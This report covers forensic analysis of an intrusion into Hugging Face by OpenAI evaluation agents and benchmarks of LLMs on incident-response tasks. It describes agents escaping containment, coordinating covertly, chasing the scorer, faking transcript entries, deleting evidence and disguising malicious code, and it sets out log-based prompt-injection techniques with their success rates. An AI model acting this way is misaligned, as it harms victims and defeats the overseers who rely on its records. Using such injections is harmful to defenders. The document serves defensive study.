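These findings rest largely on Hugging Face's own records, because the attackers' log wasn't enough to establish them, and they are only as complete as those records. For example, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that finding no bulk extraction from the database in the logs the company reviewed doesn't prove that no data was taken.

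The report originally said the five datasets contained solutions to the benchmark's challenges. Within days, on 30 July, Hugging Face revised this to say that the names and files suggested a connection to the challenges and solutions. The mistake is easy to make, as with clients.zip in the Reed case.

### Hours instead of days

Hugging Face itself estimated that the analysis took hours instead of days. Nobody ran the same analysis by hand for comparison, and the disclosure does not give the number of hours or people involved.

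In the 27 July report, Hugging Face calls reconstruction by hand impractical, which is plausible. If an analyst needed one minute to read and classify each action, the 17,613 actions would take about 294 hours, or nearly four working days for a team of ten, not counting the time needed to decode the payloads.

LRQA, an assurance and cybersecurity company, was more sceptical, objecting that there is no evidence that existing forensic methods would have failed. That's true, and those methods suited part of the work, since an ordinary script can decode the payloads once somebody has the key. But the disclosure's claim is about speed, and LRQA's objection doesn't show that the older methods would have been as fast.

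The estimate of "hours" also can't cover the whole investigation. On 16 July Hugging Face was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customer or partner data. It published the detailed timeline two weeks after it had cut the agents off, and corrected it three days later. The estimate is better read as the time for a first pass through the log. The disclosure reports the time saved but gives no error rate, so it doesn't show how accurate that pass was.

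### Comparison with OpenAI's records

When the 27 July report came out, noze noted that it was the victim's account and still lacked independent forensic confirmation. OpenAI's technical report drew on records from the attacking side, but it was not independent either.

The first match came on 20 July, before Hugging Face had published its timeline. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside storage account that the agents had used. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. It also reported that the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server had appeared in its investigation. OpenAI found the two credentials without using Hugging Face's logs, so the match is a check on part of the inventory. Two credentials are a small sample, however, and they don't show that the inventory was complete.

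The two companies also agree that the agents were inside Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI's account starts on 8 July, when agents in its cybersecurity evaluations got access to the internet, though other agents had already done so by 26 May. The first action Hugging Face recovered dates from 02:28 UTC on 9 July. The two starting dates are consistent, since the earliest steps took place on OpenAI's systems.

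OpenAI adds that the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face dataset workers (the machines or processes that handle datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories. It also says they read rows from private datasets, which may or may not be among the five that Hugging Face listed.

### What the agents' transcripts add

The best evidence about the agents themselves comes from three researchers who could read their reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the researchers' six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, along with the messages the agents had sent each other.

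They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had used the package server as a message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The 27 July report had instead described a single agent that started from scratch in each short-lived environment, yet rebuilt its tools and carried on. The message board probably explains much of that persistence, because newly started agents could pick up tools and credentials that others had posted. Hugging Face had noticed the large number of short-lived environments, but its logs could not show the message board, which was inside OpenAI's network.

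The two accounts also differ on motive. Hugging Face said it had inferred that the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had found another way to generate the right answers, but wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had got them. A log of commands can show that an agent searched a dataset, but why it did so may be recorded only in its reasoning, which a victim doesn't have.

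The transcripts mostly support Hugging Face's timeline. Activity on the message board peaked on 11 July, also the busiest day in Hugging Face's count, and the transcripts fit the company's statement that it cut the agents off on 13 July. They also help explain why the number of recovered actions fell by about half on 12 July. Many of the agents' runs ended around the start of that day, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not determine. To Hugging Face, this might well have looked like a change of tactics.

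Wijk and colleagues had even more to read than Hugging Face did. The transcripts were so long that they had to leave much of the analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents". These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

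They also found that agents had faked some entries in about 7% of the transcripts, so that the recorded command was not the one that had run. The cases they noticed were small tests, but larger ones may have been harder to spot. These were OpenAI's transcripts, not the log that Hugging Face used, but an attacker who controls a machine may be able to alter the log on it. Hugging Face could check the commands that reached its own systems against its own records, but it may have had nothing to check against for commands that affected only the outside server.

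### The trail of public links

In September a group of researchers, some of them from the start-up Parse, found a large body of publicly accessible evidence. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reports that the agents had created almost a million links with a public link-shortening service. Many of the links contained a fragment of code and a pointer to the next link. The researchers collected the links from the days of the attack and wrote programs to follow the chains. They decoded more than 80,000 payloads in about two weeks.

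An agent could post the same payload many times or never manage to run it, so this number doesn't mean that Hugging Face missed more than 60,000 actions. Hugging Face told the researchers that the payloads matched ones from its own investigation. That is reassuring about how much it had recovered, although Hugging Face made the comparison itself.

The links show that the encoding was much more varied than the summaries of the 27 July report suggest. The researchers found hundreds of formats. Some had several layers of encoding and compression around an encrypted block. The keys to those blocks were in other chains of links, so a responder who had only one chain could not have read the blocks.

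The payloads also revealed behaviour that the researchers describe as previously undisclosed. Agents had searched Hugging Face's internal Slack, its staff messaging system, for information about their evaluation, and had tried to delete evidence of their work. (OpenAI's technical report also mentions access to the messaging system, so not all of this was new.)

Hugging Face knew that the agents had used link shorteners, but it did not know about this list of links, which stayed public for more than two months. Some of the links contained the company's access keys, which it had revoked in July, before the researchers found them.

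## How accurate models are on investigation tasks

Researchers measure accuracy with benchmarks, which are sets of cases with known answers. On the benchmarks published in 2026, good models got most individual facts right but seldom got a whole investigation right. They were good at judging whether a single alert was real and much worse at finding everything an intruder had left behind. Most of these models now have stronger successors, so their exact scores matter less than the kinds of mistakes they made.

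### Precision and recall in one result

Anand and colleagues' AuditBench benchmark includes the 1.8-million-line log mentioned earlier. In its triage task, a model reads audit logs and decides whether they show an attack. Some of these logs come from OpTC, a large public dataset from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Many were too long for one prompt, so the researchers split them into 400-line chunks and had the model judge each chunk separately.

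GPT-5 flagged all five OpTC attacks. It also flagged 12 of the 145 chunks from scenarios without an attack. It missed no attack, so its recall was 100%, but only 5 of its 17 warnings were right, so its precision was 29%. The F1 score combines precision *P* and recall *R* into one number:

F1 = 2 × *P* × *R* / (*P* + *R*) = 2 × 0.29 × 1 / 1.29 = 0.45

F1 reaches 1 only if both are perfect, and a model that does badly on either gets a low score.

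The same result gives a false positive rate of 12 out of 145, or 8%, which sounds much better than a precision of 29%. The two differ because the test contained far more harmless chunks than attacks. Attacks are often an even smaller share of real alerts. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 alerts are real, and that a model flags all 10 and 8% of the rest. It then flags about 90 alerts, of which only one in nine is real. That may still be very useful, since someone now has 90 alerts to check instead of 1,000.

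Recall can also mislead. Like GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro found all five attacks, but it flagged 116 of the 145 harmless chunks. AuditBench counts an attack as found if the model flags any chunk of it, and each attack filled at least three chunks. A program that flagged chunks at random would find all five attacks about 99% of the time at Gemini's flagging rate, but only about 0.5% of the time at GPT-5's. Perfect recall is therefore good evidence of skill for GPT-5 but almost no evidence for Gemini.

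The same caution applies to figures published outside research papers. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, credits one entry in its 2026 contest for forensic agents with 98.6% recall on 552 attacks. That recall is impressive only if the agent didn't also flag much ordinary activity.

### Four tasks on audit logs

AuditBench has 51 scenarios. Anand and colleagues staged 25 of them on Linux and Windows machines and took the other 26 from OpTC. Fifteen contain no attack, and five of those are false alarms from an existing detection program. Besides triage, models had to find persistence mechanisms, exfiltration (sending stolen data out) and lateral movement (getting from one machine to another). For these three tasks, models received credit only if they gave details such as the time and the stolen file, or the machine that the intruder moved to.

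The table adds up the results for both sets of scenarios. Each cell gives the number of attacks found, then the number of false alarms.

| Task | Attacks to find | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 10 | 10 / 15 | 7 / 12 | 10 / 134 | 10 / 133 | 10 / 24 |
| Exfiltration | 7 | 7 / 3 | 5 / 4 | 7 / 37 | 7 / 18 | 3 / 5 |
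| Persistence | 9 | 5 / 3 | 7 / 8 | 8 / 42 | 7 / 25 | 4 / 18 |
| Lateral movement | 24 | 2 / 3 | 5 / 12 | 11 / 45 | 12 / 41 | 5 / 19 |

The models did best at finding exfiltration and worst at finding lateral movement, where even the best model found only half of the activity. This may be partly because one machine's log shows an outgoing connection but not what happened on the machine it reached. In that log, an administrator's remote login can look much the same as an intruder's.

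The models also made different kinds of mistakes when looking for persistence mechanisms. GPT-5 found five of the nine and raised 3 false alarms, while Gemini 2.5 Pro found eight and raised 42. GPT-5 has a much higher F1 score (0.59 against 0.27), but F1 treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Many responders would reasonably prefer Gemini's list after a break-in, because checking 42 false alarms might take an afternoon, whereas one missed mechanism can let the intruder keep access.

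The researchers examined the 19 false alarms that at least four models had in common. In 18 of them, the models relied heavily on the names of files, programs or tasks. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro treated a scheduled task called "clear_logs" as the strongest evidence. A name is weak evidence, as with clients.zip in the Reed case. Four of the 19, including a change that switched off a system's integrity checks, were hard to judge without knowing the organisation, and a person would also have had to ask the administrator.

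However, most false alarms, about 350, came from only one or two of the five models. Anand and colleagues suggest combining several models to remove them. This seems promising, but the overlap among false alarms doesn't show how many real attacks a vote among the models would also discard.

When a model found an attack, it usually explained the attack well. On a scale from 1 to 5, the explanations averaged 3.8 for triage and between 4.2 and 4.6 for the other tasks. Another model graded them, slightly more strictly than the two people who checked a sample of 30.

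### How much the set-up matters

Anand and colleagues varied five things about the set-up, and each changed the results for at least some models.

When given a compact form of the logs, the best small model matched or beat the best large one in six of eight comparisons. This comparison slightly favours the small models, because the best was chosen from three small models but only two large ones. Still, the most expensive model will not necessarily do best.

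The tests also compared raw logs with a compact form, in which each line states which program did what to which file, program or connection, and most repeated operations are removed. This cut the log of 1,782,760 lines to 3,189. Llama 4 Maverick did better with the compact form on every task where the two could be compared. Gemini 2.5 Pro did at least as well with raw logs, and much better on persistence. It found all five persistence mechanisms with no false alarms in the raw logs, compared with four mechanisms and eight false alarms in the compact form.

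Chunk size mattered more than Anand and colleagues suggest when they call performance fairly stable across sizes. On exfiltration, both Gemini models found all five staged thefts with chunks of 400 compact lines, but only two or three with chunks of 200, 800 or 1,600. Since 400 was the default, the main exfiltration scores may be somewhat high.

The second version of the prompt described typical attacker behaviour in more detail and listed harmless things to ignore, such as temporary files. It raised GPT-5 mini's F1 for persistence from 0.12 to 0.58, mainly by reducing false alarms, but made Gemini 2.5 Flash worse at triage. Some of GPT-5 mini's gain may not carry over to other logs, because the researchers wrote the new prompt after studying false alarms from some of the same scenarios.

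The models rated events as low, medium or high suspicion, and the main results count only "high". Counting "medium" as well mostly added false alarms. GPT-5 was an exception on lateral movement. It rated two of the 24 movements "high" and another seven "medium", so counting both would have raised its total to nine, with roughly 15 more false alarms.

### One alert and a whole investigation

*From Alert to Evidence* (Blackard, 2026), a SANS paper on triage agents, points out that an investigation usually takes more than a summary of an alert. SIABENCH, a benchmark in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026), tests both, so it shows how large the difference is. The models worked as agents on a Linux machine with forensic tools.

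In the triage test, each model got the text of an alert and a recording of about 10,000 packets of network traffic, then decided whether the alert was real. Of the 135 alerts, 55 were real and 80 were false.

| Model | Real alerts recognised | False alerts dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52 of 55 | 80 of 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54 of 55 | 73 of 80 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 51 of 55 | 68 of 80 |
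| GPT-4o-mini | 47 of 55 | 46 of 80 |

These scores are much better than the triage scores in AuditBench. One likely reason is that the models knew which alert to check and could search the traffic with tools, while those in AuditBench judged each chunk of a log separately. GPT-5 judged all 80 false alerts correctly, although that result is still compatible with a true error rate of nearly 4%.

The other part of SIABENCH consists of 25 investigations with 229 questions, taken from platforms that train junior analysts. They involve network traffic, the contents of a computer's memory, malicious files, phishing emails or server logs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered an average of 82% of the questions in each investigation, but it got every question right in only 8 of the 25. GPT-5 averaged 81% and fully solved five. Among older models, GPT-4o averaged 58% and fully solved three, and the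 small Llama 3.1 8B averaged 7% and fully solved none.

A model can answer most questions correctly and still complete few cases. Each case has about nine questions, so a model that had an 82% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, would answer every question correctly in about four cases out of 25. Claude did so in twice as many, which suggests that its errors clustered in certain cases. This fits Jajodia and colleagues' finding that the leading cause of failure for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 was that one answer depended on another. For example, a model that fails to extract a malicious PDF from the network traffic can't answer later questions about that PDF.

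Newer models fail less often, but their failures can be harder to spot when they are confident wrong answers rather than questions the model openly gave up on. GPT-4o gave up on 26% of the questions and answered 19% wrongly, while GPT-5 gave up on less than 1% and answered 15% wrongly. Most of the improvement came from giving up less often, and wrong answers became only a little rarer.

Some tasks triggered OpenAI's policy blocks on GPT-5, and the researchers worked around these before scoring the model. Its scores therefore show what it can do, which may be more than a responder would get from it.

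Solutions to many of the cases were online, so models could have memorised some answers. To test for this, Jajodia and colleagues reworded the cases, replaced revealing names, and added cases published after the models' training data ended. On seven of these newer cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 60% of the questions correctly, compared with an average of 71% on the benchmark, and GPT-4o fell from 58% to 37%. Memorisation may have raised the benchmark scores, or the newer cases may have been harder. The researchers conclude that memorised answers had little influence because the models ranked in the same order, but that doesn't follow, since memorisation could have raised every model's score without changing the order. On another four newer cases, GPT-4o answered 15 of 20 questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 17.

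The agent's design also affected scores here. GPT-5 scored 11 to 15 percentage points higher when it got the questions one at a time instead of all at once. Telling the models to reason before each action helped the older ones considerably but made little difference to GPT-5.

### What the intruder left on the machine

SIABENCH tests models with specific questions. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) left more of the investigation to the model. They broke into ten cloud servers of their own and copied the disks. An agent then received each copy, together with alerts and scan results from a security product, and had to report what had happened and propose repairs. Only 30% to 40% of the intruder's actions could trigger an alert, and the rest left only traces on the disk.

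The researchers scored 23 models on 280 checkpoints, with separate marks for detecting a problem and planning its repair. Three models did the marking, and sometimes they were among the models being tested. A security expert marked a sample of 60 checkpoints without seeing the models' marks and agreed with them closely.

| Model | Detection | Repair plan | Detection of persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
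| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79% | 66% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 58% | 72% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 78% | 54% | 79% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76% | 59% | 68% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73% | 53% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71% | 36% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 32% | 49% |

No model detected and repaired everything on any of the ten servers. Claude Opus 4.7 leads the table partly because its average leaves out one server. It refused every attempt at a case involving a self-spreading malicious software package and produced no report. With a zero for that server, its detection score would be 71%, behind several models that it now beats. (Most of the researchers work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, though the marks showed little sign of favouring any family.)

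The 23 models were weakest at detecting persistence, averaging 59%, compared with 75% for evidence such as malicious files, running programs and hostile addresses. A running program tends to set off an alert, which gives the agent somewhere to start. A changed start-up file does nothing until the machine restarts, so the agent finds it only by checking every place such a change could be. The models rarely did this unless told to. They still did far better than a conventional scanner that looks for known patterns, which scored 2% on persistence.

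The repair plans that failed were mostly incomplete. The models tended to suggest stopping the malicious program and deleting its file, but not replacing the passwords that the intruder had seen or checking that the fix had worked. This is no safer than the opposite mistake in the Reed case, where the firm changed the password but left the task running.

Many of these failures came from a lack of method. Wang and colleagues gave the agents a written version of the routine that an experienced response team follows, with no facts about the ten servers. Claude Opus 4.7's detection of persistence rose from 68% to 88%, and GPT-5.4's repair score on one server rose from 26% to 83%. But GLM-5.1's detection fell on two servers, by 11 and 12 points, perhaps because it stopped looking once it had covered everything in the routine. The same team wrote the marking scheme, so the routine may also have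 steered the agents towards what earned marks. The gain was large enough, though, that some of it is probably real.

### Putting the steps in order

A responder needs a timeline as well as a list of findings. *DiagChain* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could build one, using three versions of each of 23 recorded attacks: one with only the attack evidence, one with some harmless activity mixed in, and one with a broader slice of the original log. The agent had to search the evidence and rebuild the intruder's steps in order, citing the log entries behind each step.

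The best of six model configurations got 39.6% of the 849 steps right. This measure is strict because a step failed if the agent never saw the evidence, saw it but left it out, cited only part of it, or put the step in the wrong place.

Smaller models failed mostly by leaving out evidence they had already seen. Llama 4 Scout saw 72% of the relevant entries but cited only 34% in its finished timelines, while GPT-5.5 saw 85% and cited 62%. GLM-5.2, the model that Hugging Face used, saw only 67% but cited 60%, so it left out very little of what it saw. This is useful when the responder already has the attackers' log and the search is largely done, as at Hugging Face.

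Larger models more often got the order of steps wrong. Liu and colleagues compared matched steps in pairs and found that GPT-5.5 put 83% to 100% of the pairs in the right order, depending on the kind of case. Its timelines were therefore probably right in outline, with some steps out of place. Even one such error can be serious for a responder, for instance if it puts the theft before the login that made it possible.

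Letting GLM-5.2 take more than 15 turns brought in more evidence but made the order of events less stable. Changing how the agent worked helped more. In a test on 12 cases, the agent kept a draft timeline, revised it as it went and checked that evidence supported each step. This raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 76% with search alone to 94%, and cut the share of relevant evidence left unused from 31% to 5%.

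A timeline should also distinguish attempts from successes, as Hugging Face's inventory of credentials had to. *SecLog-Bench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web request that contains a command to read a server's password file. The server's log shows that it answered the request normally, but does not show whether it ran the command or sent the file back. Confirming both requires an audit log and a record of the network traffic.

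The benchmark contains 216 short sets of matched entries from all three kinds of log. A model has to classify each set as showing preparation, execution, a result, or too little to tell. The best of eight models scored 44%, compared with 25% for always giving the same answer. Some of the right answers were based on faulty reasoning. Two human reviewers, who started from a suggested label, agreed on 92% of the sets before discussing them, so the categories seem clear enough.

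### The accounting firm's questions

Models are most accurate when the answer is in a few log entries they already have. In SIABENCH, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered all the questions about scanning and other reconnaissance, and GPT-5 got 90% of them right. Both correctly answered 81% of the questions about what malicious code had run. Most of the accounting firm's questions after the Reed break-in are broader than these.

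Jajodia and colleagues measured 71% accuracy for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 67% for GPT-5 on questions about how the intruder got in. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 74%, so the newer models showed no visible progress on these questions. The two newer models did better on what the intruder took, scoring 83% and 92% respectively in SIABENCH, and GPT-5 got seven out of seven in AuditBench. On stolen credentials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 64% and GPT-5 scored 86%. Each of these figures is based on a few dozen questions at most.

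The most dangerous question to leave to a model alone is whether the intruder still has access, because a partly right answer isn't much use. The best model in *SecRespond* scored 79% on persistence. If that meant the model had a 79% chance of finding each persistence mechanism, then on a machine with three it would find them all only about half the time. The intruder may also have access to other machines, and tracing movement between machines was the task models did worst on in AuditBench.

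None of these scores measures attribution (working out who was behind an attack). SIABENCH leaves out questions that need outside knowledge, such as the name of a ransomware family. Logs may also not show who the attacker was, as Hugging Face found.

### From staged attacks to real ones

Real investigations are probably harder than these tests, mainly because someone has usually done part of the search before the model starts a test. For most of the OpTC attacks in AuditBench, the researchers found the attack first, then extracted the 20 seconds of log around it. A responder doesn't know which 20 seconds to extract. DiagChain gives some idea of how much a wider search lowers performance. In long attacks, GPT-5.5 saw evidence for 94% of the steps when it had only attack evidence to search, 85% with some harmless activity added, and 72% with the broader slice of the log.

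Every investigation in SIABENCH and every server in SecRespond also involves a real intrusion. A model that always assumes the worst therefore loses little of its score on these tests, but in practice it could lead a team to search for an intruder who doesn't exist.

Jajodia and colleagues assume that all the files needed for an investigation are intact and available. This excludes missing evidence, which may be the most common problem in practice, since expired logs were the main source of error for Li and colleagues' agent. AuditBench also leaves out intruders who try to deceive the model.

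The samples in AuditBench are also small. A model with a true recall of only 55% would still find five attacks out of five about one time in 20, so a difference of one or two attacks between models is very weak evidence that one is more accurate.

Some features of the tests make them more realistic. *SecRespond* uses attacks chosen to resemble activity seen on 372 real compromised servers. *SIR-Bench*, another 2026 benchmark, derives its 794 cases from 129 anonymised patterns of real incidents. It measures whether an agent finds new evidence or only repeats the alert, which is close to what a responder wants to know.

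Anand and colleagues check models' answers against the known ones and compare the models with one another, but not with human analysts working through the same logs under time pressure. Low scores therefore don't show that people would do better.

According to the SANS Institute, there was no established way to grade a full investigation that an agent had carried out by itself, so judges in the forensic-agent contest had to devise their own checks. Several wrote software to test the contestants' software.

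## How logs mislead a model, and how responders check its findings

The benchmarks above used logs that nobody had written to fool the model. In a real case, the intruder writes part of the log, other parts may be missing or unreadable, and an AI attacker may leave nonsensical text. A model that scores well on benchmarks can still draw false conclusions from such evidence, so responders need checks that don't depend on trusting the model.

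### Text that the intruder wrote

Many systems record the username typed in a failed login, and web servers record the address a visitor requests. Anyone who can send a request can therefore put text into a victim's logs without breaking in. If a model later treats that text as an instruction, the attacker has carried out a prompt injection. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) therefore argues that any system that feeds logs to a model should treat them as untrusted input.

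Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how well this works. For each test they generated 200 synthetic log entries, 120 of which recorded attacks, and planted text in one field of every attack entry. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then labelled each entry as harmless or malicious, summarised it, or recommended a response.

Plain orders to ignore earlier instructions rarely worked, and text made to look like encoded data never did. Text presented as coming from the victim's own security staff made the model label 68% of the attacks harmless. Text that imitated the end of the log and then gave a verdict spoiled 96% of the summaries, which left out the attack, played it down or marked it as needing no action. One summary described an obvious attack on a database as routine traffic.

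The kinds of text that failed to mislead the model provide a rough baseline. The model labelled none of those attacks harmless, so it could evidently recognise them, unless the odd text itself made it suspicious.

Pandey and Bhujang also tried three simple defences, and the best of them cut the average success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%. That average makes the defences look better than they are, because it includes kinds of text that hardly ever work, and an intruder would use the kinds that work. The table shows how often the most effective kind succeeded in each case.

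| Defence | Labels | Summaries | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Prompt marks log text as untrusted data | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Same, and a filter removes suspicious phrases | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Same marking, and the model must pick from fixed answers | 33% | 38% | 20% |

Fixed answers performed best on average, but for labels they did worse than marking the text as untrusted. This may be because limiting the model's answers doesn't change how it reads the evidence.

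I would be wrong to carry these percentages over to a current model.

The test used GPT-4o mini, a small and old model, and showed it synthetic logs one entry at a time. Such results also go out of date quickly. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulator from earlier studies, and it predicted that plain instructions would hide 92% of attacks, but the real figure was zero. Responders also have more than one log. In the Reed case, the intruder chose the archive's name but did not control the firewall's byte count, so a model can check the planted text against that count.

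*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested newer models on a related task. Eight models acted as agents that read cloud logs to find faults and could run commands to fix them. The logs contained harmful commands, mostly disguised as repair instructions. The share of trials in which a model tried to run the planted command ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86% for Llama 3.3 70B. When the prompt told the models only to report faults, not fix them, seven of the eight fell below 2%, but Llama still tried in 30% of trials.

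Noticing planted text did not always protect a model from it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the text in 72% of trials, yet in 19% it tried to run a risky command of its own rather than the planted one, which it never did in 50 trials with harmless logs. Shah interprets the results for Claude Opus 4.6 in the same way, but the evidence for Opus is weaker. Opus tried risky commands in 16% of trials with planted text and 18% of trials without it, so the text did not make it riskier overall. In 9% of trials, however, the command it tried was the planted one.

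Filters that scan for prompt injection helped very little. Microsoft's caught one of 32 planted texts and Google's caught none, though both detected the same texts outside a log. Taking away the agent's ability to change anything is much safer, although the agent can still write a false report. A forensic agent seldom needs to make changes. According to SANS Institute's *SANS Names the Five Winners of Find Evil!* (2026), almost all of the 123 finalists in its contest for forensic agents used code, rather than instructions to the model, to block attempts to alter the systems under investigation.

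Another protection is to show the model less of the log. Luo and colleagues' Sieve system shows the model a few sample lines, and the model writes a script that searches the rest. If 40 of 5 million events belong to the attack, a random sample of 100 lines will include one of them less than once in 1,000 tries. But an intruder who can send a million requests can raise those odds, and Sieve also shows the model an example of each message format. Luo and colleagues suggest that a person review the scripts for critical logs, and that the system generate a script several times and compare the results.

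### Gaps that the model fills

A model may answer a question even when the logs don't contain enough evidence to settle it. Michelet, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Hey GPT-OSS, looks like you got it*, gave gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, a timeline from a computer in a suspected data theft. The timeline showed that someone had connected a USB drive, but it contained no definite evidence that anyone had copied the file to the drive or switched the internet connection on or off. The prompt required a yes or no, and the model gave the answer that matched the suspicion described in the prompt every time.

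The prompt was partly at fault because it did not allow the model to answer that the evidence was inconclusive. A responder can allow that answer, as Cadet and colleagues did. It is probably also wise to leave the suspicion out of the prompt where the task allows, though Michelet and colleagues did not test either change.

Encoded data creates a similar risk. At Hugging Face, a model that read only the unencoded text could have correctly listed the secrets there, and a reader could easily have mistaken this for a complete list of what the agents took.

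A model can make mistakes even when the logs are complete. Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to study the attackers' transcripts. One agent left out a large amount of data when it made a chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another reported several nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

The agents' findings also depended heavily on what the researchers asked for. A search of the transcripts for deception missed the faked entries. A later search for tampering found faked entries in 96 transcripts, but still missed the tampering by the agent that had founded the message board. A model's report that it found no sign of tampering is therefore weak evidence that none occurred, even if the model has searched every file.

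### Traces left by AI agents

The Hugging Face attack added a third source of error, because its logs contained large amounts of material that no human intruder would have left. The best-known account of this problem is *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body. It was published on 27 July, the same day as Hugging Face's own timeline. Nearly 700 heads of corporate security contributed to it, according to iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise*. Rob T. Lee, a co-author, wrote for the SANS Institute that the team that handled the incident had reviewed the post-mortem.

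The post-mortem describes logs filled with thousands of lines of incoherent text. Technically skilled steps were followed by malformed, pointless commands, and agents repeated actions that had already succeeded. Lee calls some of the text "agent monologues". These are hard for a model to analyse because an agent's remark that it has copied a database looks like a record of an event, but the agent might have been planning the copy or might have been mistaken.

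The agents had also scattered code from the benchmark around Hugging Face's network. The code was harmless but closely resembled rootkits, and when responders couldn't tell the difference, they rebuilt the machine. They rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure from clean images, which are stored copies of a system in a known good state. The look-alike code made this take longer than expected.

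This was a sensible decision because rebuilding a healthy machine takes some hours of work, while leaving one real rootkit in place could have let the attackers back in. Rebuilding also meant that responders didn't need to identify every suspicious file. Lee concludes more broadly that rebuilding is better than reconstructing an attack path that may be partly hallucinated. That is true for getting the intruder out, but a rebuilt machine doesn't show what the intruder read or copied, so Hugging Face still needed its timeline.

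The post-mortem's advice on which log entries deserve attention is more doubtful. According to iTnews, it recommends discarding malformed commands as routine and paying closer attention to hallucinated text. Setting the malformed commands aside would be safer than discarding them, because encoded data can look malformed until somebody finds the key. Failed commands can matter too. Fortune reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed, but that together the actions gradually opened a way in.

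An analyst can easily read too much into repeated actions. The post-mortem suggested that the agent repeated actions because its parallel copies had lost track of what the others had done. A month later, Wijk and colleagues described agents that deliberately reproduced one another's discoveries and posted the results to the message board. When one agent found a weakness in Hugging Face's dataset system and another confirmed it, hundreds more began targeting the same system. Some of the repetition was therefore probably intentional. A model reading only Hugging Face's logs should treat the reason as uncertain.

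Agents also described their own work misleadingly. One submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under a title that presented it as draft diagnostics. The analysis agent that reviewed this episode for Wijk and colleagues didn't clearly state that the submission was malicious and deceptive, even though nobody had planted an instruction to mislead it. The researchers found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind their analysis agents, often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

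The post-mortem also recommends that companies plant more decoys, such as fake credentials, because agents can't easily tell them from real ones. An alarm from a decoy is strong evidence of an intrusion, since nobody has a legitimate reason to use the decoy. But *Agentic Cloud Decoys* points out that a decoy the intruder can write to is an ideal place to leave text meant to mislead the defender's model.

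### Checking one false sentence

Suppose the accounting firm in the Reed case gives its logs to a model, and the draft report contains this sentence: "The intruder copied the client records at 02:29 and lost access when the firm changed Reed's password." But the time comes from a firewall clock that is probably six minutes slow, nobody has established what was transferred, and the server contacted the same outside address again after the password change.

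The responder can start by asking for the log entry behind each claim. Some agents in the SANS contest enforce this with gates that, according to the SANS Institute, block a finding unless the agent can tie it to a real artefact. Such a gate stops the model from inventing a log entry, but it might let this sentence through. The model could cite line 5 for the transfer, line 4 for the client records and the record of the password change for the loss of access. All three entries exist. But line 4 proves only a file name, and the password change proves only that the old password no longer works. Someone still has to read each entry and decide whether it supports the claim. The contest's safeguards don't prevent bad inferences from real evidence, so SANS's statement that they had "effectively ruled out" fabrication is true at most of invented evidence.

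Ordinary code can then test the claim about access by searching the firewall log for all traffic from FILES01 to 198.51.100.77. The search returns lines 5 and 6. Line 6 records a connection on 5 March, after the password change, so responders can't accept the claim unless somebody finds an innocent explanation for that connection.

Lee's *Introducing Protocol SIFT* describes a framework in which the model decides which forensic tool to run, the tool produces the evidence, and the model interprets the tool's output. The model is not allowed to summarise raw data directly. This doesn't remove all errors, and the SANS Institute admits on a contest event page that Protocol SIFT "hallucinates more than we'd like".

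A query can also be wrong, like the Sieve script that recognised only one of two formats for failed logins. The responder should therefore test it on data where the answer is known. Wijk and colleagues had to estimate the times of most of the agents' actions, so they tested their method on about 139,000 known times, hiding each one in turn and estimating it from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. This test was too easy because the known times tended to cluster together, so they also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. Their estimates were right to within a few minutes.

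A second pass works best when it starts from the logs and tries to refute the first account. One winning entry in the SANS contest, Protocol SIFT++, includes a "Skeptic" that reruns the tools for this purpose. In one judge's test, the system withdrew a rootkit finding it had previously confirmed. Another winning entry, TRUDI, received a briefing containing planted indicators of compromise. It searched for them, found nothing and rejected the briefing. In the Reed case, a second pass that tried to refute "lost access" would look for ways in that don't need the password, and should soon find the scheduled task in line 3.

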